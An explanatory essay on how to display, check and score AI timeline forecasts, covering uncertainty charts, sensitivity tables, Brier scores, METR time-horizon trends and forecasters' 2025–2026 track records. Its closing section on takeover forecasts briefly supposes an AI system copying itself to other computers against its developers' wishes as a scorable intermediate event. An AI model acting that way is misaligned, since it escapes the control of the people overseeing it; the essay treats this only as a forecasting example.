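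A band can also show the wrong uncertainty. A trend line may have a precisely estimated slope even though individual results scatter widely around it. Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, tested whether 257 academic economists would notice the difference. (The published version is *The illusion of predictability* (2012).) The economists read about a payoff Y that rose by about 1 for each unit of effort X, with random variation that had a standard deviation of 29. They had to say how much effort would make a positive payoff 95% certain. The answer is:

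X = (1.645 × 29 − 0.32) / 1.001 ≈ 47

Here 0.32 is the average payoff with no effort. Most economists who saw the usual table of statistics gave an answer below 10, but an effort of 10 gives only about a 64% chance of a positive payoff. These are the shares who answered below 10, including for a noisier dataset where the right answer was 82:

| What the economists saw | Less noisy data | Noisier data |
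|---|---|---|
| Table of statistics | 72% | 67% |
| Table, scatter plot and size of the random variation | 61% | 41% |
| Scatter plot only | 3% | 7% |

The plot helped much more when there was no table to distract from it. Yet most of the economists who saw only the plot, including some of the most accurate, complained that they didn't have enough information. They also spent less time on the questions. Only 9% of the people Soyer and Hogarth contacted finished the survey, so economists in general might do better or worse, but the low response rate can't easily explain such large gaps between groups.

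Readers of AI trend charts can also mistake uncertainty about the trend line for uncertainty about individual systems. A narrow band around METR's trend line would show how well the data determine the line, but the next AI system could still land well outside it. A forecaster should say which kind of uncertainty a band shows and keep the data points visible.

### Quantile dot plots

A quantile dot plot divides a forecast into equally likely outcomes and draws each one as a dot. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so readers can get a probability by counting dots. The invented forecast would have two dots by the end of 2027, eight from 2028 to 2031, eight from 2032 to 2060 and two after that.

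People estimate probabilities quite accurately from dot plots. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, cites an experiment in which people did this better with dot plots than with smooth density curves. According to *MetaExplorer* (2023), several other evaluations found that dot plots support statistical judgments better than intervals do. But dot plots need explaining. In pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people unfamiliar with dot plots found them fuzzier than density curves, and ranked them as more concrete only after an explanation.

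Readers may also misunderstand what a dot represents. In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues interviewed 13 visitors to election forecast sites, and 12 of them mistook marks such as dots for real things like votes, districts or polls. Readers of an AI forecast could easily think that 100 dots are 100 experts, and so mistake a probability for the share of experts who predict an outcome. A label saying "each dot is one possible future" might prevent this.

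The evidence on trust is mixed. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) took participants through ten simulated US presidential elections and let them choose which forecast website to use. By the last election, 44% of the choices in the main experiment were for a text summary, 37% for a dot plot and 18% for intervals. But the midterm study, which showed more than a thousand people real forecasts of the 2022 governor elections, found that an interval display had the strongest effects on nearly every measure, including trust. The dot plot gained the most trust after the results were known. The websites in the simulation differed in their displays, not in forecast quality, so choosing one over another doesn't show that people understood it better.

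### Animated sample outcomes

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation that shows one possible outcome at a time. For the invented forecast, it might show 2030, then 2047, then 2029. Viewers see the outcomes vary instead of having to interpret a shape. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* reports that these animations tend to reduce laypeople's errors in estimating the size of an effect.

A still chart can apply the same idea by showing many sampled trend lines. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) uses example charts to illustrate an advantage of this. When uncertainty is high, a weak pattern disappears among the samples, whereas a single line with a band can leave the pattern looking clear however wide the band is. These examples were not a test on readers.

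People may stop watching an animation early. In the invented forecast, the event happens after 2060 or never in one future out of ten, so someone who watches ten random frames has a 35% chance of seeing none of those futures (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The animation is also lost when a newspaper prints the chart or an AI system summarises it.

Yang and colleagues tried a more elaborate animation, based on a game show, in which balls bounce down a pegged board and pile up into a dot plot. In the simulated elections, 34% of final choices were for this version when the only alternative was a plain dot plot. The game-show version differs from an ordinary outcome animation in several ways, so the result may be due to the game format as much as the movement.

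### Several curves in place of one

The dispute over AI 2027 showed that very different curves can fit the same data. Drawing several of them makes this obvious, which a band around one curve can't do because the band is usually calculated on the assumption that the curve has the right shape.

*Striking a Balance* (2024) tested how many forecasts to draw, using real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths with the name of the disease removed. In two experiments with 695 and 389 people, participants saw every forecast, a selection, or various summaries, and predicted the outcome four weeks ahead. People who saw eight forecasts, one from each cluster of similar ones, made the best predictions and were less surprised by the outcome. Participants may have put more trust in displays that summarised more heavily, and no design was best on all 14 measures.

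The forecasts agreed well with the actual outcome in only one of the five datasets. That favours a display that keeps unusual forecasts, and a band might have done better if the forecasters had been more accurate. Nobody knows how accurate forecasters of AI timelines are, so keeping their unusual forecasts seems sensible.

Readers who see several curves may count them to estimate a probability. If four of six curves reach a milestone by 2030, a reader could infer a 67% chance, even though the forecaster may have drawn some of those curves only to show that they fit the data. Zou and colleagues tested one possible remedy, drawing some lines thicker or less transparent than others. This did not harm people's perception of the overall pattern, but very faint lines made the range look narrower, so fading an unlikely slow-progress curve may lead readers to ignore it. Zou and colleagues weighted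 each line only by how many other forecasts were nearby, so their experiment can't show how readers would respond to weights based on a forecaster's judgment.

### A break between data and extrapolation

A chart can mark where measurement stops and extrapolation begins, for example with a vertical line, a change from a solid to a dashed curve, or a gap. *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (2021), a paper on election polls, describes a forecast chart with a vertical line at the current day and a band that widens towards election day. The line keeps readers from mistaking the whole curve for data.

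Nobody seems to have tested how much such a break changes readers' confidence in an AI forecast. It could make everything to its left look certain. The points on METR's chart are themselves estimates with wide ranges, so a forecaster who marks the break should draw those ranges too. The paper on polls also warns that a widening band assumes the forecaster can estimate the uncertainty adequately, which is difficult when unknown future events matter. A war that stops chip production would be such an event for an AI forecast.

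### Labels for measured and judged inputs

Intervals, dot plots and animations can show only uncertainty that somebody has turned into numbers. They leave out doubts about whether the model is right or how an input was chosen. Labels could convey some of these doubts. In the invented model, for example, they could mark the six-hour time horizon as a measurement and the 2,000 hours needed to replace an engineer as a judgment.

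The closest evidence comes from three experiments by Fygenson and colleagues with 923 people. Participants played a grid operator who had to switch off a power line if the wind might exceed 50 miles an hour. They saw a wind forecast with a 50% band, and most also saw a label giving the forecasters' confidence in it. In the first experiment, a "low confidence" label made people more likely to switch off the power when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely when it was 50% or 75%. A "high confidence" label made little difference.

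The bonus payments depended on the probabilities in the chart, not the label, and the low-confidence label made people less likely to make the better-paid choice in all three cases. In a real forecast, low confidence would be useful information, but Fygenson and colleagues say it is an open question how much it should change a decision. Their experiments show that people take such labels into account without being told how to, but not that people use them well.

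If AI forecasts work the same way, labelling an input "judged" would affect readers more than labelling it "measured". That would be useful for a forecast like AI 2027's, where most inputs were judgments. But labelling one input is different from labelling the whole forecast, because readers would have to work out how much that input affects the forecast.

Plain words are probably good enough to show how confident a forecaster is in a number. Several visual codes, such as icons that fade as confidence falls, had similar effects to text, but people associated red, yellow and green with danger more than they did the other codes. A red label on an input estimated by judgment might therefore suggest that AI is dangerous, when the forecaster only means that the number is a guess.

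The labels "measured" and "judged" are also too simple for some inputs. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements, but someone chose which years to include. Labeling it "measured, 2019 to 2025" would show readers those years and take little extra space.

### A sensitivity table

A sensitivity table shows readers which judgments affect the answer, which labels alone don't do. In the invented model, lowering the required time horizon from a year of work to a month moves the median from November 2031 to October 2029, the same shift as shortening the doubling time to four months. A reader who disagrees with the forecaster and thinks engineers are easier to replace can find a date in the table that fits that view.

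Changing one assumption at a time can hide the effect of two being wrong together. With both changes, the median moves to August 2028. A table of every combination would be unreadable, so it makes sense to show the assumptions that matter most and add one combination that gives an early date and one that gives a late date.

There is little direct evidence on how people read such tables. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a focus group that saw a related table, which listed sources of uncertainty with plus and minus signs for the direction of their effect. The whole group found it confusing and thought the signs cancelled each other out. A table of dates should avoid that mistake because it has no plus and minus signs. But readers might average the dates, or take the earliest and latest as the limits of what could happen.

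### Saying what would change the forecast

Forecasters can also state in advance what evidence would change their dates. For example, a forecaster might write, "If time horizons double only every ten months through 2028, I will move my median to at least 2033." Readers then know what the forecast depends on and have something to check before the milestone arrives.

Participants in the focus group rated concise statements about uncertainty as easier to understand than complicated ones. But someone can find a sentence clear and still misread it, especially if the wording is vague. For example, "I would update if progress slowed" omits how much progress would have to slow and how far the forecast date would move.

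In the simulated elections, text summaries did well on trust, but they described the forecast and not what would change it. Nobody seems to have tested how readers respond to statements about what would change a forecast. Such statements also can't cover everything, because forecasters often change their minds for reasons they hadn't thought of, as the AI Futures Project did when it rebuilt its model.

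### Costs to readers

Earlier experiments found that stating a range lowers trust in a source only slightly. A complicated display may lower it more. All 13 people whom Yang and colleagues interviewed before the midterms disliked complexity and preferred simple displays, though these also gave an illusion of certainty. *Vistrust* (2023), a study of charts about COVID-19 and crop disease, found that complex charts can reduce trust. Some newsrooms leave uncertainty bands out of election charts for this reason. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), a journalist explained that the parties' lines already overlap so much that adding bands makes the chart too full. Another suggested writing the average first and then the range in brackets. The invented forecast would then read "2031 (2027 to 2060)", which fits in a headline.

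Better displays may do little to increase trust. In 25% of answers before the election, people in the midterm study explained trust in the forecast by its agreement with what they already believed, and in only 2% did they mention that it took uncertainty into account. People with strong views on AI may also judge a timeline forecast by whether it agrees with them, whichever display the forecaster chooses.

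Caveats work only if people read them, as the footnote in AI 2027 showed. A range in the same sentence as the date is harder to miss than a footnote or a paragraph on limitations, but an AI-written summary may still leave it out.

A display of uncertainty can also make guesses look like careful measurements. The invented forecaster judged only three points. They imply that the chance by the end of 2040 is between 50% and 90%, but a 100-dot plot needs a position for every dot, so it might show 62 dots by then or 80. The number depends on the plotting software, but readers who count the dots will think the forecaster chose it. A forecaster with only three judgments can avoid this by publishing the four counts (10, 40, 40 and 10) and saying that they are guesses.

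## Judging a forecast by its inputs and its record

A forecaster can show every range honestly and still start from bad assumptions. To check those assumptions, a reader has to restate the forecast in plain words, list the inputs that drive it, vary them, test the method on past data, and see how earlier predictions turned out. Nobody has tested whether people who do all of this judge AI forecasts any better, but evidence supports some of the steps.

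### Taking a forecast apart

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a convenient example because it is short and includes its reasoning. Cotra expected that by the end of 2026 some AI system would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that this task length would be less than about 15 hours, and the same chance that it would be more than about 40.

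A reader may be unable to restate another forecast this way because the forecaster never gave a success rate or said which tasks count. The evidence that restating helps is indirect. In Leong and McKenzie's experiment, people who thought one should ignore irrelevant neuroscience rated bad explanations much lower than other people did, but they had chosen that approach themselves.

Cotra's forecast has four main inputs. They are a starting time horizon of about five hours, the roughly 400 days between that measurement's system (Claude Opus 4.5, from late November 2025) and the end of 2026, a doubling time, and a judgment about whether the faster recent trend would last. Changing only the doubling time, using the figures that ryan_greenblatt gave for different periods, produces these results:

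| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend | 19 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 22 hours |
| 135 days | 2025 | 39 hours |

The pace of 2024 therefore led close to Cotra's median, and the pace of 2025 led almost exactly to the 80th percentile. The forecast thus implied only about a 20% chance that progress would match or beat its most recent rate. A reader could have questioned that in January, though it is much easier to notice afterwards.

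The starting point may matter less than METR's range for Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over 20, would suggest. Cotra was forecasting a later METR measurement on similar tasks, so an error that inflates every system's time horizon would affect both the start and the end. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found this pattern, in which the time horizons were uncertain but the doubling time was stable. Varying the inputs therefore requires considering which errors would occur together.

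To test a method on past data, a reader can fit it to earlier results and check it against later ones. For example, applying the 135-day doubling time to Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, would have predicted about 7 hours. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, but its range was wide enough to include both 7 hours and the 6 hours implied by the long-run trend. Cotra changed her mind partly because of that estimate and partly because Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

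Varying inputs and testing on past data have both worked on AI forecasts, but only in a few cases. Using both on the AI 2027 model, titotal found an error that had moved the median by nine months. The evidence for scoring forecasts is stronger, though it comes from other topics. In a series of surveys by Zhu and colleagues, people who forecast well early on tended to forecast well at the end too.

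### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
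| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also means that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 if she says 60%, and a worse score of 0.33 if she says 90% to sound more impressive (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81).

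Calibration is a narrower test. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, but her forecasts may still not be useful. Suppose that half of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance. Another gives 80% to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.16 against 0.25, where lower is better) because she separated likely events from unlikely ones.

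A single outcome does little to show which of two forecasts was better. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by some date, another gave 50%, and the date passes without it. That outcome had a 90% chance if the first forecast was right and a 50% chance if the second was, so it favours the first by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, even though their Brier scores (0.01 and 0.25) are far apart. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now think it about 64% likely that the first was better. If AGI had arrived, the outcome would have favoured the second by 5 to 1.

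AI 2027's original model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected model gave 30%. If 2027 ends without one, that will favour the corrected model by a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.45, or about 1.6 to 1.

Five independent results of 1.8 to 1 would multiply to about 19 to 1, but AI questions are rarely independent. One year of fast progress can make a cautious forecaster wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue, so five misses may provide little more evidence than one.

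### The record from early 2025 to late 2026

The most direct attempt at a scorecard is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and in October 2026 compared those views and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected too little progress, AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These are some of the comparisons:

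| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
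| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's and still far too low.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given a Millennium-level result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and the Brier score for that forecast will be 0.86 if the September solution is confirmed.

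The errors went in both directions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Todd says events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in AI 2027, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts but still too fast overall. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that AI had fallen short of a reasonably plausible fast case in which systems would already have had an eight-hour time horizon. GPT-5 had just reached a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

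The same month, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the widely shared AI 2027 graph reached four hours at the end of 2025, and doubted that any system would get there that year. None did, and the best measurement in April 2026 was still 1.5 hours.

Todd's scorecard also has a bias that is hard to avoid in October. Events can show months early that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but nobody can be sure that one was too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, for example, may turn out to be too high, but it can't count as a miss yet. The bias could make the overall pattern look more one-sided than it is, but it can't explain the benchmark results, which passed the forecasts by wide margins a year ahead of time.

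Todd gave ranges for five of his forecasts, and two of the results fell outside them. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time. The size and shared direction of the misses are better evidence of a mistake than their number, and Todd names two causes. He expected progress to fall between the old trend and the faster trend since 2024. He also treated a benchmark score's rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% would have been closer.

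An expert panel made a similar error in spring 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

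The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. At that rate, the time horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, after another 1.2 doublings. But the median expert gave an eight-hour time horizon an even chance by 2030. If that means mid-2030, the doubling time would have to rise from seven months to nearly three years. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may expect a slowdown. Others probably didn't check their two answers against each other.

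Cotra's revised forecast may be too high. In March, Cotra guessed that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on METR's kind of software task, up from a median of 24 hours in January. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, put recent systems at about a working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours at 50% success, the January median was too low and the March guess is too high so far. But the update covers only public systems, and Cotra had warned that METR might not be able to measure horizons that long.

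Cotra also questioned whether very long time horizons mean anything. A one-hour bug is hard to split between people, but a year-long software project is usually many smaller jobs, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred short tasks. If AI agents can manage the division of labour, a system that reliably does two-week tasks might also complete much longer projects. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could take two months. A forecaster who predicts "1,000 hours" may therefore be right about what AI can do but never get a measurement to score the forecast against.

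### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw cheap solar power, argued in November 2026 that extrapolations of METR's chart were badly wrong about real work. Naam had already written a sceptical article about AI improving itself, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

Naam compared two sets of estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete with 80% success. Naam made the first by converting systems' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. The second came from data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI agents on their own staff's work. For matching systems, the converted figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best systems on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes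 and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

The 12-minute figure is hard to reconcile with some of OpenAI's own statements. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November post that Naam used, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. But "able to do" doesn't imply a particular success rate, and tasks at work are often not well defined. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models.

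One objection that Naam discusses is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. That matters much more at 80% success than at 50%. Take the earlier hypothetical system with a time horizon of five hours and a β of 0.5, and suppose that 15% of tasks at every length can't be done by anyone. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the system now has to succeed at 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones:

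| | Every task is possible | 15% are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 44 minutes | 6 minutes |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the system would have no 80% time horizon, however capable it was. This is mostly not a problem for METR's tasks, because a person has completed them.

At 50% success the gap is much smaller. OpenAI's 46% suggests a time horizon of two to three hours on internal tasks, while METR's is a working week, around 15 times as long. Knowledge of the project could explain most of that difference, given METR's finding that engineers who knew a codebase were 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" refers to a researcher who knows the project, METR's 40-hour tasks might take such a person two to eight hours. This assumes that METR's finding, which comes from much shorter tasks, holds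 for week-long ones.

The scoring also differs. A program scores most of METR's tasks, and METR says AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. There is also reason to expect a real difference in ability. Newsroom America says companies have improved AI at coding and mathematics through training that relies on automatic checks, which is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

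Other objections concern the data. For the latest systems, Naam converted ECI to METR time horizons instead of using measured ones, so any error in the conversion would also affect the ratios. Such conversions are especially doubtful given Lewis's argument that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. Anthropic may also be well ahead of OpenAI and Google in using AI for research, but it has not published comparable data, an omission Naam calls irresponsible.

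Whether the gap is growing matters most for forecasts. A constant 133-fold gap is only about seven doublings, which would delay a milestone by 25 months at METR's latest rate. A growing gap would mean AI is improving more slowly at real work. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests the opposite, since it has doubled from 23% in March. If β is 0.5, that rise implies 2.1 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every 3.3 months, which is about as fast as METR's trend. The doubling time would be 6.7 months if β is 1. OpenAI says its researchers now give agents more complex tasks. If those tasks are harder than earlier ones of the same length, progress would look slower than it is.

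Todd and Naam can both be right, because Todd mostly compared forecasts of benchmarks and revenue with the results for the same quantities, while Naam compared a benchmark extrapolation with success at somebody's job. For a forecast about replacing researchers, success at the job is closer to what the forecaster needs, because good researchers notice when a task is impossible and change the plan, and an agent that just fails at the task hasn't replaced them.

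### Independent checks and decision triggers

Few readers have time to do all this themselves. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, recommend that institutions do it for the most influential models. They want outsiders to attack the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and keep comparing predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling and macroeconomics. They also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. (The RAND review itself began as text drafted by GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.)

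METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard independence can be. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report, and said it redacted extensively to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know how much is missing, but they can't change the inputs or rerun the analysis the way critics did with AI 2027.

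Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust different signals are, giving high ratings to trends in computing power and investment and to the general movement towards earlier dates, and low ratings to specific dates. The ratings cover consistency and independence, not accuracy. The high rating for the movement towards earlier dates is open to question, because the review also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

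Because the dates are unreliable, they advise officials to prepare for several futures and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess. Their examples include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Governments should base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities, even before anyone sells them, but can base help for workers on job losses and wages, provided that they build the programmes beforehand.

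People may find it hard to agree on when such a trigger has occurred. According to Cotra, by March 2026 AI agents working from very precise specifications had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. In November, METR's result was about one week, and OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. An official could use these results to argue either that AI had passed the several-week threshold in the spring or that it was still far from it. A usable trigger would have to specify the tasks, the success rate and the organisation that measures it. Sarma and colleagues caution against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, and they see the indicators mainly as a way to organise regular reviews.

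### What can't be scored in time

Scoring is least useful for takeover probabilities. If AI takes control, the result comes too late to help anyone choose between forecasters, and if it doesn't, the result is very weak evidence about which forecasters were better. For example, the 2022 tournament's median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Human survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

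Forecasters can make intermediate predictions instead, such as whether AI will outperform people at most jobs by 2035, copy itself to other computers against its developers' wishes, or cause a disaster costing over a trillion dollars. Some of these match steps in Carlsmith's argument, so their outcomes would replace guesses about those steps with facts. They would also show which forecasters understand AI progress. But Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones, and early results from the tournament didn't show that either side was more accurate.

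An intermediate result also doesn't settle how much the final probability should change. Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance of an AI takeover by 2060, and an AI system then copies itself without permission. One thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if a takeover is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, so she moves to 17%. The other thinks the chances were 30% and 20%, so he moves to 7%. Their estimates imply that they gave the event a 23% and a 20.5% chance of happening. Those predictions can now be scored, but the event doesn't show whose takeover forecast is closer to the truth.
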